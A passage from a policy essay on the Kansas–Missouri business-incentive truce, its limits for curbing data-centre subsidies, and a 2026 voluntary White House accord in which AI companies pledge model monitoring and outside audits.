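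Kansas and Missouri failed to agree on a truce in 2014 and 2016. Kansas feared that some companies would leave the area if neither state could pay them to stay, though a Missouri senator thought this very unlikely. Kim attributes much of the competition to politics. Kansas's governor, Sam Brownback, had cut taxes heavily and cited companies arriving from Missouri as evidence that the cuts worked. Laura Kelly, who became governor in 2019, wanted to reverse his policies and gained politically from ending the competition.

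In 2019 Missouri passed a law that would take effect only if Kansas reciprocated (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Parson Signs Bill to End the Missouri-Kansas Border War*). Kansas Governor Laura Kelly responded with an executive order. Under the truce, a company that moved 100 jobs across the border and added 50 could receive state incentives only for the 50 new jobs (Knezevic 2019, *Kansas and Missouri End Incentives Border War*). Cities' tax breaks remained in dispute, and the Southeast Missourian reported that Kelly threatened in her order to end the deal if Missouri's local governments did not stop offering more generous breaks.

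Both states tested the truce early. Missouri offered Waddell & Reed, a financial company, $62 million in state incentives to move from Kansas, arguing that the deal predated the truce, but the company stayed. Kansas offered a construction company $20 million in 2020. Even so, economists in the region believed for some time that the truce was working, according to KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of 'border war' truce* (2025).

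Kansas and Missouri competed again over two major sports teams, despite their agreement meant to prevent such competition. In 2024 Kansas offered to help pay for new stadiums with a type of bond that its order did not mention by name, as the local broadcaster KSHB 41 noted. Missouri responded in 2025 by offering bonds for up to half the cost of a stadium and $50 million in tax credits, according to the construction magazine ENR.

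Missouri's limits were due to expire on 28 August 2025. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1171* summarises a bill to keep them, but the bill did not become law in time. In September, Kansas City, Missouri, repealed its part of the truce.

Kansas still says it follows the agreement. In 2026 the insurance broker Lockton began building a headquarters in Leawood, Kansas, with tax breaks that Keegan, in *Lockton breaks ground on new headquarters in Leawood, Kansas*, puts at about $125 million and Hammill (2026), in *We're watching these Leawood developments in 2026*, puts at $152 million. Lockton will move about 1,500 jobs from Missouri and add about 500. Kelly told Keegan that the agreement allows the deal because Kansas rewards only expansion. Tuohey, in *The Border War Truce's Predictable (and Predicted) Problem*, replies that the new jobs might have come anyway and that he warned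 of this loophole in 2019.

The truce probably saved money while it lasted, without losing the region many jobs. The political scientist Nathan Jensen (2019) found that companies in one of Kansas's main incentive programmes were not significantly more likely to create jobs than similar companies outside it.

### Would a truce work for data centres?

The Kansas City truce would have done little to limit data-centre subsidies, because it made an exception for new jobs and a new data centre usually adds jobs to a region. A proposed agreement among more states covers only incentives for individual companies, not the general exemptions that most data centres use. Kim reports that by 2023, 15 states had introduced bills to join it and one had passed its bill.

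A better agreement would have to cover those exemptions, local tax breaks and cheap power, and it would need many more members. Companies in Kansas City mostly wanted to stay in the area, so an agreement between two states could work. But a company planning a data centre can choose among dozens of states, and sometimes the Gulf as well. Compliance would be easier to check than it is for safety spending, because tax exemptions are written into public laws. Many voters now dislike data centres, so governors gain less from attracting them and may be more willing to agree to a truce.

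Even if every state kept an agreement to end subsidies, the main benefit would be to state budgets, because in Jensen and colleagues' model, ending a 6% discount on servers would barely change safety and could raise or lower it. A state that wants safer AI would have to spend some of the savings on safety work or support rules that limit what developers do.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will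 check whether these controls work, and an independent board committee will oversee them.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four commitments do not limit compute, subsidies or the speed of development, and they require no minimum spending on safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Chinese developers did not sign the accord.

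The outside auditors could still make conditional subsidies more practical. A government that wanted to tie subsidized compute to safety work would need someone with access to a developer's records, and the signatories have already agreed to give an evaluator access. But under the accord, the auditor judges whether controls work as intended. To enforce a subsidy contract, it would also have to measure how much compute the developer uses for safety and report the result to the government.
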